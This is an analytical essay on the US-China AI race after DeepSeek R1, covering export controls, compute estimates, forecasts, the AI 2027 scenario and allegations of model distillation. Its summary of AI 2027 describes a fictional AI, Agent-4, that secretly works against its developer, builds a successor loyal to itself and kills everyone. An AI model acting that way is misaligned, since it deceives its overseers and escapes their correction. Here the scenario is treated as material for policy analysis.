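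A commenter on *Dario Amodei On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, the LessWrong copy of Amodei's essay, asked whether he was deliberately underemphasising R1-Zero. The organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1. The complaint is fair because Amodei's arithmetic concerns the cost of a known kind of model, and R1-Zero's main contribution was to show publicly that a model could learn to reason without worked solutions.

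Even if Amodei was right that DeepSeek was on trend, the assumption that catching up is expensive still fails, because the trend lowers that cost every year. He and Brundage disagreed about how remarkable DeepSeek was but held almost the same views on replication cost.

### How long a lead

In March, Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the think tank CSIS, argued in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that it was unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two, even with extremely aggressive export controls. He cited China's combination of state money, smuggled chips, espionage, experienced recruits from foreign companies and genuine innovation. He still thought American companies would probably reach AGI first. Like Amodei, he was surprised by DeepSeek's nationality but not by its efficiency.

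Allen was describing the lead the United States could hope to keep, whereas most other estimates from these months described the gap at the time. Foundation for American Innovation's *U.S. Companies Are Helping China Win the AI Race* (2025) reported that most experts its author spoke with put the gap at six to nine months at most. In May, the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future estimated in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) that the gap was three to six months, and thought it was shrinking. The company expected Chinese models to lead at times or in some sectors, but thought China was unlikely to take a lasting lead over the United States by 2030.

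Recorded Future relied partly on Chatbot Arena's Elo scores. A gap of *d* points means that users prefer the higher-rated model with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

According to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 103 points in January 2024 to 23 in February 2025. Those gaps correspond to users preferring the American model in 64% of comparisons at the start of the period and 53% at the end, which is close to a tie on typical chatbot questions. The gap could be much wider on harder work, and Amodei considered Sonnet far better than V3 at real-world coding.

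The scores also cover only publicly available models. Heim and Huang pointed out in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* in late January that American companies keep some of their best capabilities private, while Chinese companies share their progress openly. Comparisons of released models therefore tend to understate the American lead, though neither writer tried to estimate by how much. This is a good reason to treat three months as a low estimate.

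The same gap in months can also represent very different amounts of work. Allen cites Epoch AI's estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and computing resources 4.6-fold, for a combined yearly gain of 13.8-fold. At that pace, a follower three months behind needs about twice the effective computing to catch up, one six months behind nearly four times as much, and one a year behind about 14 times. Allen called calculations with this figure highly oversimplified, but they show why a lead of a year or two would still be large.

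### What the extra chips are for

Lennart Heim, a co-author of Pilz and colleagues' 2023 paper on access and performance effects, thought that too many people were watching the wrong gap. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he predicted that China would probably match American models that year. He did not think this would decide much, because the United States had about ten times as much computing capacity. (The chart with the article gives shares of 77% and 12%, which is closer to six times.)

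He compared chips to production lines. A company with fewer lines can still make a flagship product, but it cannot make many units, try out many other products or spread its fixed costs as widely. Similarly, a country with few chips can concentrate them on training one excellent model but then struggle to serve it to customers. He and Huang estimated that AI companies typically used 60 to 80% of their computing power for deployment even before reasoning models increased demand. Some of this deployment computing also improves later models, because companies train on text that their current models generate. If AI systems become something like remote employees, a country with ten times the computing power can employ ten times as many.

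Heim also expected the shortage to affect training eventually. DeepSeek had needed about 2,000 chips for V3, while American companies were building data centres for hundreds of thousands. He estimated that replacing a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s would take 300,000 of Huawei's best chips, and that the replacement would use more energy and be harder to engineer. Heim and Huang thought DeepSeek's efficiency may have depended on having many chips to experiment with. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had described a fourfold disadvantage in computing, with a factor of two from training efficiency and another from data efficiency.

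Brundage agreed that chips were important but found this less reassuring, arguing that even second place would give China very powerful military and economic capabilities. Heim and Huang conceded part of this, since a shortage of chips would hamper mass surveillance much more than a use that needs only one person and one copy of the model. The total number of chips therefore matters a great deal for a scenario about economic growth, but much less for one in which a small group uses AI to design a weapon.

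### Open weights and the problem of who pays

Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most sweeping claim about open models, writing in the title of *Import AI 397*, an issue of his newsletter, that DeepSeek meant "AI proliferation is guaranteed". He focused less on R1's test scores than on the 800,000 examples DeepSeek had used to turn Qwen and Llama models into reasoning models. He concluded that a government trying to control reasoning models would have to control chips and electricity, and also keep the models' written reasoning from leaking out. OpenAI had made o1 harder to copy by hiding its reasoning from users, but Clark thought this form of control was useless once anyone could download R1 and generate as many examples as they liked.

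The replication projects suggest that Clark was right about the mechanism but dated it too late. Sky-T1 had appeared before R1, and Clark's figure of 800,000 examples greatly overstated how many a developer needs, since s1 needed only 1,000.

The release spread the abilities of only one generation of models, though Clark called it a one-way ratchet. The next generation would spread in the same way only if someone published it or others copied from closed models.

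Rhodium Group argued that if developers of free, open models in China or elsewhere kept pace, companies could lose the case for investing huge sums in closed models.

OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and spent about $5 billion on research computing. If it earned the 50 to 75% margin on all of that revenue, but could profit from its models for only four months before a rival matched them, it would make $0.6 billion to $0.9 billion, less than a fifth of its research computing bill. This rough calculation overstates the problem, because customers do not all leave on the day a rival catches up and OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly.

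Allen imagined a worst case in which AI resembled the drug industry without its patents. A typical new drug costs the largest companies about $2.4 billion to develop over 10 to 15 years, but a generic manufacturer can copy it for a tiny fraction of that. Patents give the inventor time to recover that money. AI companies have much weaker protection, and Allen doubted that Chinese courts would enforce it.

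Unlike a generic drug, which works as well as the original, a copied model has to compete with any newer models the leader has released. Investors have so far kept paying for that temporary lead, but this does not show that they will earn their money back.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepSeek Made It Even Harder for US AI Companies to Ever*, adds that cheaper AI could reduce Nvidia's profit on each chip, even if it increases the number sold.

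### Why the same model supported opposite views of export controls

Some analysts concluded from R1 that the export controls had backfired. Carter Price and Brien Alkire of RAND argued that limits on chips had pushed companies like DeepSeek to optimise, which lowered their costs. *Deepseek* (2025), from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that controls had only delayed Chinese innovation and that Washington would have to reassess its strategy. In the earlier CSIS commentary, Yasir Atalan wanted narrower controls but also better enforcement against the black market.

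Allen had three answers to the claim that a scarcity of chips had made DeepSeek innovative. First, every leading AI company already had a strong financial reason to become more efficient, and DeepSeek's parent company had been obsessed with efficiency before any export controls existed. Second, China's progress should be compared with what it would have achieved with unlimited chips, which might have put it ahead of the United States. Third, Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so most of the chips it could not sell to China went to American customers.

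The timing also weakens R1 as evidence that export controls failed. The first controls, in October 2022, limited both a chip's processing power and the speed of its connections. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a compliant chip. But Nvidia reduced the connection speed of its existing A100 by blowing fuses on finished chips, and made the H800 with minor design changes. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not ban the modified chips until the following October. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, so R1 is good evidence that the 2022 rules were badly designed but weak evidence about their replacements.

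Analysts disagreed about whether export controls had to keep China below a capability threshold or limit its total computing capacity. Suppose the United States has ten chips for every Chinese one, and a new algorithm doubles what each chip can do. The ratio is still ten to one. If national power depends on how much AI work a country can do in total, withholding a chip now denies China twice as much work as before, so controls have become more valuable. But if what matters is whether China can build a model of a certain ability at all, the algorithm has halved the number of chips it needs. Once China has that many, further restrictions can't stop it from building the model.

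Amodei took the first view, although he also had a threshold in mind. He thought that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips, and that the controls were not designed to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands. He argued that a billion dollars' worth of trade can be hidden but a hundred billion cannot. R1 only shows how many chips a model of o1's class needed, so it cannot settle whether he was right about the millions.

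Leahy, the AI safety campaigner, rejected the choice between more and fewer chip controls. He wrote that as long as AI research remained unregulated, American innovations would reach other countries within a few months, so any lead was "a fleeting illusion". He proposed restricting research on the most powerful systems, including research by American companies, which neither side of the chip debate had proposed.

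Even people who shared Amodei's premise could doubt that the controls would keep China below a million chips. Allen's sources told him that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than two million chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Each of Huawei's best AI chips needs two dies, about 75% survive final assembly, and each delivers roughly 60% of an H100's performance at inference. That makes the equivalent of about 450,000 H100s:

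$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{2} \times 0.75 \times 0.60 = 450{,}000$$

Heim's figure was three million dies, equivalent to about a million H100s. Allen expected Huawei to have millions of its own chips within a year or two, though he thought they were dramatically worse than Nvidia's for training. He also disputed the Financial Times report that SMIC had raised the share of its AI chips that were usable to 40%, because his sources said it was still 20%.

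### Forecasting platforms

In October 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects probability estimates from volunteers, asked whether a Chinese model would rank in Chatbot Arena's overall top three within a year. The question listed Alibaba, 01.AI and Zhipu AI as examples of Chinese developers, but not DeepSeek. The 88 participants' final forecast was 30%. R1 reached third place on 23 January 2025.

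About two months earlier, three days after DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview, the platform's consensus was 24%, three points lower than at the end of October. That release was the strongest early sign of a short lag, but it had not yet raised the forecast. By the close, the consensus had risen only to 30%, despite the releases of V3 and R1. Still, events given a 30% chance should happen fairly often, so this was a much smaller error than ruling out a Chinese success.

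Bettors on the Polymarket exchange were more confident in American companies, but they were betting on the narrower question of which company would have the top-ranked model at the end of January. Mousterou (2025) recorded the odds on 3 January as 83% for Google's Gemini, 13% for ChatGPT, and 2% for all developers without their own entry combined, including the Chinese ones.

After R1, forecasters took DeepSeek seriously but did not expect it to win. On 12 March, Metaculus users gave a 26% chance that a Chinese model would outscore all of OpenAI's on Chatbot Arena at the end of the month, and none did. In May, the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a question about the score of DeepSeek's best model at the end of 2025. These questions differ too much from the October one to show how much opinion had changed.

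### Who changed their mind

Leahy's change of view is the clearest in these months because his earlier and later statements are both on record. But he made them two years apart and said the situation had become worse in the meantime, so R1 may not have been the cause. Most of the other analysts either fitted R1 into views they already held or had given no earlier estimate for comparison.

| Author | View before R1 | View after R1 | Documented revision? |
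|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy | Non-Western countries pose no appreciable risk (2023) | American innovations reach other countries in months | Yes, though R1 may not be the cause |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative's volunteers | 24% chance of a Chinese model in the top three within a year | 30% when the question closed | A small rise, also covering the release of V3 |
| Amodei | The US needs stronger chip controls | The controls matter even more | No, a stronger case for the same policy |
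| Heim | Efficiency helps followers catch up and leaders move ahead (2023) | The same, and China will probably match US models in 2025 | No, the same model applied to a new case |
| Brundage | By his own account, the same since GPT-2 | Followers catch up quickly and for less | No |
| Allen | No earlier figure in his paper | A lead of more than a year or two is unrealistic | Not shown, though he says the gap has narrowed |
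| Clark | No earlier estimate in his newsletter | The spread of reasoning models is guaranteed | Not shown |
| Rhodium Group | Attributes confidence in protecting investments to US officials | Doubts that developers can protect them | No, the earlier view was not its own |

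## AI 2027 and the argument that compute preserves the US lead

The best-known scenario published after R1 is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, from April 2025. It follows two fictional companies: OpenBrain, an American company whose AI systems take over its research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027, and DeepCent, a Chinese company trying to catch up. The five authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. They aimed for predictive accuracy and gave numerical estimates of China's position.

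| Date in the scenario | Setting | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | An open-weight model matches Agent-0, OpenBrain's latest public model | OpenBrain releases the stronger Agent-1 |
| Mid-2026 | China has about 12% of the world's AI compute | Beijing starts to nationalise AI research and pool its chips |
| Mid-2026 | DeepCent is about six months behind | Chinese intelligence plans to steal OpenBrain's weights |
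| August to October 2027 | DeepCent is two months behind, after the theft | OpenBrain is afraid to pause |

### How the settings drive the plot

In AI 2027, China does most of what it does because it is short of chips. According to a footnote, it has the equivalent of 3 million H100s in mid-2026, twice as many as a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million added, 800,000 come from Huawei's chips, 450,000 from smuggled Nvidia chips and 250,000 from legal imports.

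AI 2027 places DeepCent six months behind OpenBrain, and OpenBrain's other competitors three to nine months behind. DeepCent is therefore about level with the American runners-up, and the American lead is mostly the lead of one company.

In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027, when the model can already triple the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. Both sides briefly have the same model, but OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute and pulls ahead again. By August it leads by two months, which equals years of ordinary progress because AI systems now speed up research 25-fold at OpenBrain and tenfold at DeepCent.

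The two-month lead matters most in the autumn, when OpenBrain finds signs that Agent-4, its newest system, is working against the company. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to an older model. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause could give China the lead. In the race ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, which eventually kills everyone.

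In AI 2027, DeepCent has slipped to three months behind OpenBrain by November, and China's leader offers large concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning. They had also wanted to continue in October, but then their reason was that the lead was small. A longer lead would give them time for safety work, but they would have to choose to use it that way.

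In the other ending, the United States merges its leading AI projects. A contingency plan drawn up that August would have raised OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%, against DeepCent's 10%. With more compute, OpenBrain is able to switch to systems whose reasoning people can read, and it builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. In the AI Futures Project's summary, China's weaker AI accepts a deal for resources in deep space. China's small share of compute therefore makes the good ending possible as well. If China had as many chips as the United States, merging the American projects would gain much less time.

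*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that many reports from the first days left out DeepCent and the race between the US and China, so many Chinese readers probably missed this part of the scenario.

### Why open models drop out

In AI 2027, open models play almost no part after early 2026. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's text, gave his reasons in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. He put the best open models a year or two behind the leading companies and expected that gap to last. In the scenario, AI goes from roughly its 2025 level to superintelligence in about the same time. So when the leaders pass human level, open models are only somewhat better than the best systems of 2025, and nobody can use them to keep a superintelligence in check. Alexander also expected Meta and DeepSeek to come under pressure not to release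 models that could help hackers.

Alexander's figure of "a year or two" for how far open models lag does not fit the scenario very well. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by one of the scenario's authors, has OpenBrain finish training Agent-0 in May 2025, so an open model that matches it in early 2026 is eight to ten months behind. The figure was also a strange description of the actual gap in April 2025, three months after R1 had matched o1. Alexander may have been counting unreleased models, but that would add months rather than a year.

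A shorter lag between OpenBrain and open-weight models could change the plot of AI 2027. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, and outside testers find that a version fine-tuned on biological weapons data gives amateurs dangerously good instructions. The public is safe only because the weights stay on OpenBrain's servers. An open model nine months behind would match Agent-3-mini in April 2028, after superintelligence has arrived. With a three-month lag, it would come out in October 2027, around the time of the committee's vote, and pausing Agent-4 would not stop it. OpenBrain's accelerating research would probably lengthen the lag, but AI 2027 has no branch in which it stays short.

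### The case in "Why America Wins"

Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China. The AI Futures Project answered them in a blog post, *Why America Wins*, arguing that "in the end, it all comes down to compute".

The post starts from the 2024 distribution of the world's advanced AI chips: 75% in the United States, 15% in China and 10% elsewhere. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found the same American and Chinese shares in a dataset of 500 systems, though the dataset may miss undisclosed systems. The group expected little change by 2027. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on chips as American ones, and the group estimated that export controls made computing about 60% more expensive for them. At those rates, Chinese companies would buy about 16% as much compute as American ones, slightly less than the 20% implied by the 2024 shares.

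American companies divide their chips among competing projects, which makes the US lead shorter than a five-to-one advantage in compute would suggest. The group estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's compute, OpenAI 5 to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. It assumed that China would start pooling chips in 2026 and put 10% of the world's compute into one national project, while the leading American project would grow to 15 to 20%, or 1.5 to 2 times as much. The group called these assumptions conservative because they combine weak enforcement of export controls with fast pooling in China and hardly any in the United States.

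Better algorithms could in principle make up for fewer chips. *AI 2027* assumes that neither country can keep a large advantage in algorithms, because companies read each other's papers, study each other's models and hire each other's researchers. Aschenbrenner had expected well-kept secrets to put the United States years ahead. In *AI 2027* the secrets leak, and the US lead comes mostly from chips. The two assumptions come from different people, so the difference does not show that anyone changed their mind.

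The group also doubted that China's many engineers would help enough. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so adding people brings diminishing returns. In the group's model of AI-driven research, a workforce 1,000 times larger, with every member as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold. The group wrote that, by comparison, a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would make little difference.

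That does not follow from the numbers. If the same relationship held at every scale, speed would be proportional to the workforce raised to the power ln 25 / ln 1000, or 0.47. Twice as many researchers would then work 1.4 times as fast and four times as many 1.9 times as fast, which is about the size of the compute gap the group relies on. The exponent is rough, and the 1,000-fold workforce is more skilled, which makes 0.47 too high for a change in numbers alone. But if China had such an advantage in talent, it would matter. The group's better argument is that China may not have one, because the United States recruits researchers from all over the world.

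The argument also holds only for a limited time. The group expected China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States enforced its controls strictly and extended them to chipmaking equipment. With weak enforcement, it thought a slight American lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030. The group considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but its members' median dates were later. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030, when, by the post's reasoning, weak enforcement would leave the United States with almost no lead.

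Later estimates fit the scenario's compute shares well. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). That was about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. The scenario's path from 1.5 million to 3 million would suggest a similar figure for the end of 2025. Another Epoch AI estimate puts the world's working stock at 16 million, which would give China about an eighth.

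The leader's 15 to 20% is less certain. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had under 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, an average of at most 8% each. One of them would have to double its share in two years to reach that range. The *Compute Forecast* for Europe 2031, a later scenario that builds on Dean's work, gives the AI Futures Project's split for 2026 as 87% for the United States and 11% for China.

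### From a compute gap to months

*Why America Wins* gives both a compute gap of 1.5 to 2 times and a lag of three to six months, without a formula that connects them. The following check, which is not the group's own, adapts the earlier formula for a follower with a smaller budget. If training compute grows by a factor *r* each year and the leader has *k* times the follower's compute, then

$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln k}{\ln r}$$

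If compute grows fourfold a year (*r* = 4), a 1.5-fold gap equals 3.5 months and a twofold gap equals 6 months, which is close to the group's range. Dean expects the leader's total compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, and at that rate the same gaps equal 4.0 and 6.8 months.

This calculation assumes that the follower's algorithms are as far behind as its models. If algorithmic improvements leak immediately, the follower benefits from them too. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms, so the follower's effective compute would grow about 16-fold a year instead of fourfold, and every lag would be half as long.

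| Compute gap | Example | Lag if algorithms are as late as models | Lag if algorithms leak at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | American project with 15%, Chinese with 10% | 3.5 months | 1.8 months |
| 2 times | American project with 20%, Chinese with 10% | 6 months | 3 months |
| 5 times | OpenAI with 5%, DeepSeek with 1% | 14 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | OpenAI with 10%, DeepSeek with 1% | 20 months | 10 months |

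The group's two main claims therefore pull against each other. The leakier the secrets, the less a given compute advantage is worth in months.

The last two rows test the argument, and R1 does not fit them. DeepSeek had a fifth to a tenth of OpenAI's compute and should have been 7 to 20 months behind, but it matched o1 four months after OpenAI unveiled it. Amodei's explanation, that the first reasoning models needed little compute, would account for the difference. OpenAI also spread its chips over many other projects and customers. For both reasons, a company's total compute is a poor guide to its lead on any one model, at least while a method is new.

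A comment on the post, which received no reply, raised the related problem that the United States would probably use more of its compute to serve customers than China would. Dean expects the leader to spend 28% of its compute that way in 2026. If the Chinese project served nobody, the leader's advantage in research compute would fall to between 1.1 and 1.4 times, equivalent to about three months at most.

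### How the authors dealt with R1

The group called R1 very impressive but gave three reasons not to see it as a sign that China had better algorithms. The first was that early reports had put the training budget at $6 million, while later analysis suggested that "the real cost was probably closer to $1.6 billion". The two figures are not comparable, since the $1.6 billion covers all of DeepSeek's servers and the $6 million covers only its final training runs.

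A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that it confused training cost with capital expenditure, and said DeepSeek's figures for the training run added up. Someone replying on the authors' behalf agreed that "we unintentionally conflated training cost and capital expenditure". The authors had intended to correct people who compared DeepSeek's $6 million with the $500 billion planned for Stargate or Microsoft's $80 billion budget for AI.

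That aim is fair, and a comparison of hardware supports it. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, xAI's Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, had $7 billion worth of hardware. That is over four times the estimate for all of DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek was small by American standards, but larger than the $6 million figure suggests. The comparison doesn't show how efficiently DeepSeek trained V3, which was the commenter's question.

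The two also argued about efficiency but did not reach agreement. The commenter thought DeepSeek had been far ahead since V2 in 2024. The other person replied that American companies do not publish the training costs of their small models, and that Google might have trained some of its Flash models for less than $6 million. That person accepted that DeepSeek may have led among models of V2's size, but not by more than six months.

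The second reason was that DeepSeek had bought its chips just before the sanctions took effect, so such successes would become harder. This account is only partly right, because DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which the first controls still allowed. The conclusion that such successes would become harder holds if the later controls work better.

The third was that Western models released around the same time offered better performance for their price. Google's Flash models are a reasonable example. But price is weak evidence about algorithms, because a company can sell below cost.

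### Other objections

China can build power stations faster than the United States, and several readers thought this would decide the race. The group replied that a country needs electricity for AI only once it has the chips. Dean forecasts that AI will use about 50 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2027, or 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. The group conceded that energy would favour China if the decisive period came in the 2030s.

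Commenters questioned the post's case on talent, which relies on immigration, by pointing to deportations and hostility to foreigners. One, who worked between academia and industry, knew two Americans with doctorates in technical fields who were thinking of leaving. A reply conceded that the concern about recruitment was plausible and added that politics could also damage relations with the allies that supply chipmaking equipment.

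Another commenter asked whether China might be hiding its spending. According to the reply, China was very unlikely to spend more than $50 billion secretly and cost-effectively on chips in 2025, and anything less would not change much on top of roughly $50 billion from private companies. The first claim is persuasive, but the second is not, because an extra $40 billion would nearly double Chinese spending and cut the American advantage from four times to a little over two.

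The largest omission in AI 2027 is a Chinese attack on Taiwan. In the scenario, Chinese officials discuss a blockade or an invasion but do neither, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC still makes over 80% of American AI chips in August 2027. One commenter sketched three outcomes of a conflict: both countries lose access to TSMC, China captures it, or the United States keeps it. Others thought capture was practically impossible because the factories are so delicate that the Taiwanese could wreck them in hours. China could still gain by cutting off the supply, because the United States depends on it more, although TSMC's American factories, Intel and Samsung would replace some of it. AI 2027's forecast of stable compute shares therefore depends on peace in the Taiwan Strait until 2028.

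### Whether R1 changed the scenario

R1 certainly influenced the justification for AI 2027's numbers. A footnote supporting the six-month lag notes that R1 came out about a month after the full version of o1. It argues that the true gap was wider, since OpenAI had probably had a model of R1's ability for several months before releasing o1. In *Security Forecast*, another supplement, Dean (2025) wrote that DeepSeek had brought open models closer to the American leaders. He expected companies to care less about security through 2025 as a result.

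No published evidence shows that R1 changed the settings in AI 2027. The authors wrote a complete draft, scrapped it and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They have not published what the earlier drafts assumed about China's compute, DeepCent's lag or open models. They may have shortened the lag to six months after January 2025, or they may have already settled on six months and found R1 consistent with it.

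## Distillation and the dependence of cheap replication on the leader's models

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain because ideas leak and spies steal a set of weights. Real followers have the simpler option of sending questions to the leader's model and training on the answers. If R1 was cheap because DeepSeek did this with OpenAI's models, a leader can raise the cost of replication by restricting access. OpenAI could do little to make the next R1 expensive if the low cost came instead from the spread of knowledge about reasoning models.

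### Allegations and answers

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that soon after R1's release, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking o1's reasoning, which was hidden from users. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the referees of its Nature paper that R1 had not learned to reason by imitating OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3-Base's training data contained answers from OpenAI's models, but this proves little, since any recent web data probably includes some. DeepSeek has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot check its denial.

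OpenAI repeated the accusation in a February 2026 letter to members of the House China committee, describing evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

Anthropic published the first detailed figures later that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and it attributed 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that none of the three companies had responded by publication.

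In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, would require assessments of distillation campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The next day, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but he named no company. He also wrote that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals but sell for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. A State Department cable did name DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* adds that the Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations.

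In July, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used outputs from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, in its new Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly objected that the evidence was missing (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Taboga notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that Claude's outputs went into K3's training. OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

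Three US security agencies made the strongest claim in a joint advisory on 8 September, in which they named six Chinese companies. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy. China's commerce ministry called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The same article gives the counts that Anthropic published that month.

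| Company | Anthropic's count in February 2026 | Anthropic's count in September 2026 | Period of the September count | Average per day in that period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None given | 151 million | May to July | 1,640,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | None given | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
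| Xiaomi | None given | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | None given | | |

These attributions come only from Anthropic, which competes with everyone on the list. Its count for Alibaba also rose a lot after June, when it told senators in a letter that there had been 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Either the traffic then grew very quickly or Anthropic had missed much of it at first.

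None of the accused companies seems to have admitted anything. The closest thing to an admission is a former ByteDance researcher's remark, cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), that Chinese laboratories use distillation as a shortcut to avoid investing in their own data.

### What a follower gets from the leader's outputs

When a language model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers described in 2015, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the text, so the student can only learn to make that text more likely. The two training objectives, which the student tries to minimise, are

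$$L_{\text{full}} = \sum_t \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t)$$

Here *p_T* and *p_S* are the teacher's and student's probabilities at position *t*, *v* runs over all possible tokens, and *y_t* is the token the teacher generated. If the teacher assigns 60% probability to one word and 40% to another, the student receives both probabilities in the full version but only one word in the text version. All the allegations concern the text version.

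Text is still very useful. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says developers mainly use it for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, to give a model its first examples of reasoning in a new field. The examples need to include the teacher model's reasoning as well as its answers. Followers can also have the leader's model write practice tasks or grade a student model's work. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, but Lambert doubts that this helped much, because grades are noisy and the strongest models are too expensive to use on that scale.

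Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation cannot copy a whole model. It lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training, but the developer still needs a base model, chips and a team.

### Where imitation should fail

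Taboga gives a reason to expect copied models to do badly on long tasks. A student that only imitates learns from the situations its teacher got into. Once it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it faces a situation its training never covered, so it has no example of how to get back. Suppose that at each step it leaves the teacher's path with probability *ε*, independently of earlier steps. The chance that this happens at least once in a task of *T* steps is

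$$P = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T$$

With *ε* = 0.001 and *T* = 1,000, a student that is right 99.9% of the time would go off course in about 63% of tasks (1 − 0.999^1000).

A model trained with reinforcement learning practises on its own attempts, including the bad ones, and so learns to recover from mistakes. Taboga's formula has no term for recovery, but we can add one by replacing *ε* with *ε*(1 − *h*), where *h* is the share of its mistakes that the student repairs.

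| Steps in the task | Goes off course, no recovery | Goes off course, repairs nine mistakes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

A model that repairs nine in ten of its mistakes can handle tasks ten times as long at the same risk, so the ability to recover matters as much as accuracy.

The formula probably overstates the problem. Most programs and proofs can be written in many ways, so a student model that departs from the teacher's solution may still reach a correct one.

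DeepSeek's small models, which learned to reason only by imitation, are the obvious counterevidence. Epoch AI compares these models' scores by size.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
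| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME, about nine tenths of R1's score. Epoch AI estimates that the examples are roughly 5,000 tokens each. If every token counted as a step and the chance of a fatal mistake at each step, *ε*, were 0.001, fewer than 1% of answers that long would avoid one. To get 72.6% of them right, the model must have made a fatal mistake less than once in 15,000 tokens.

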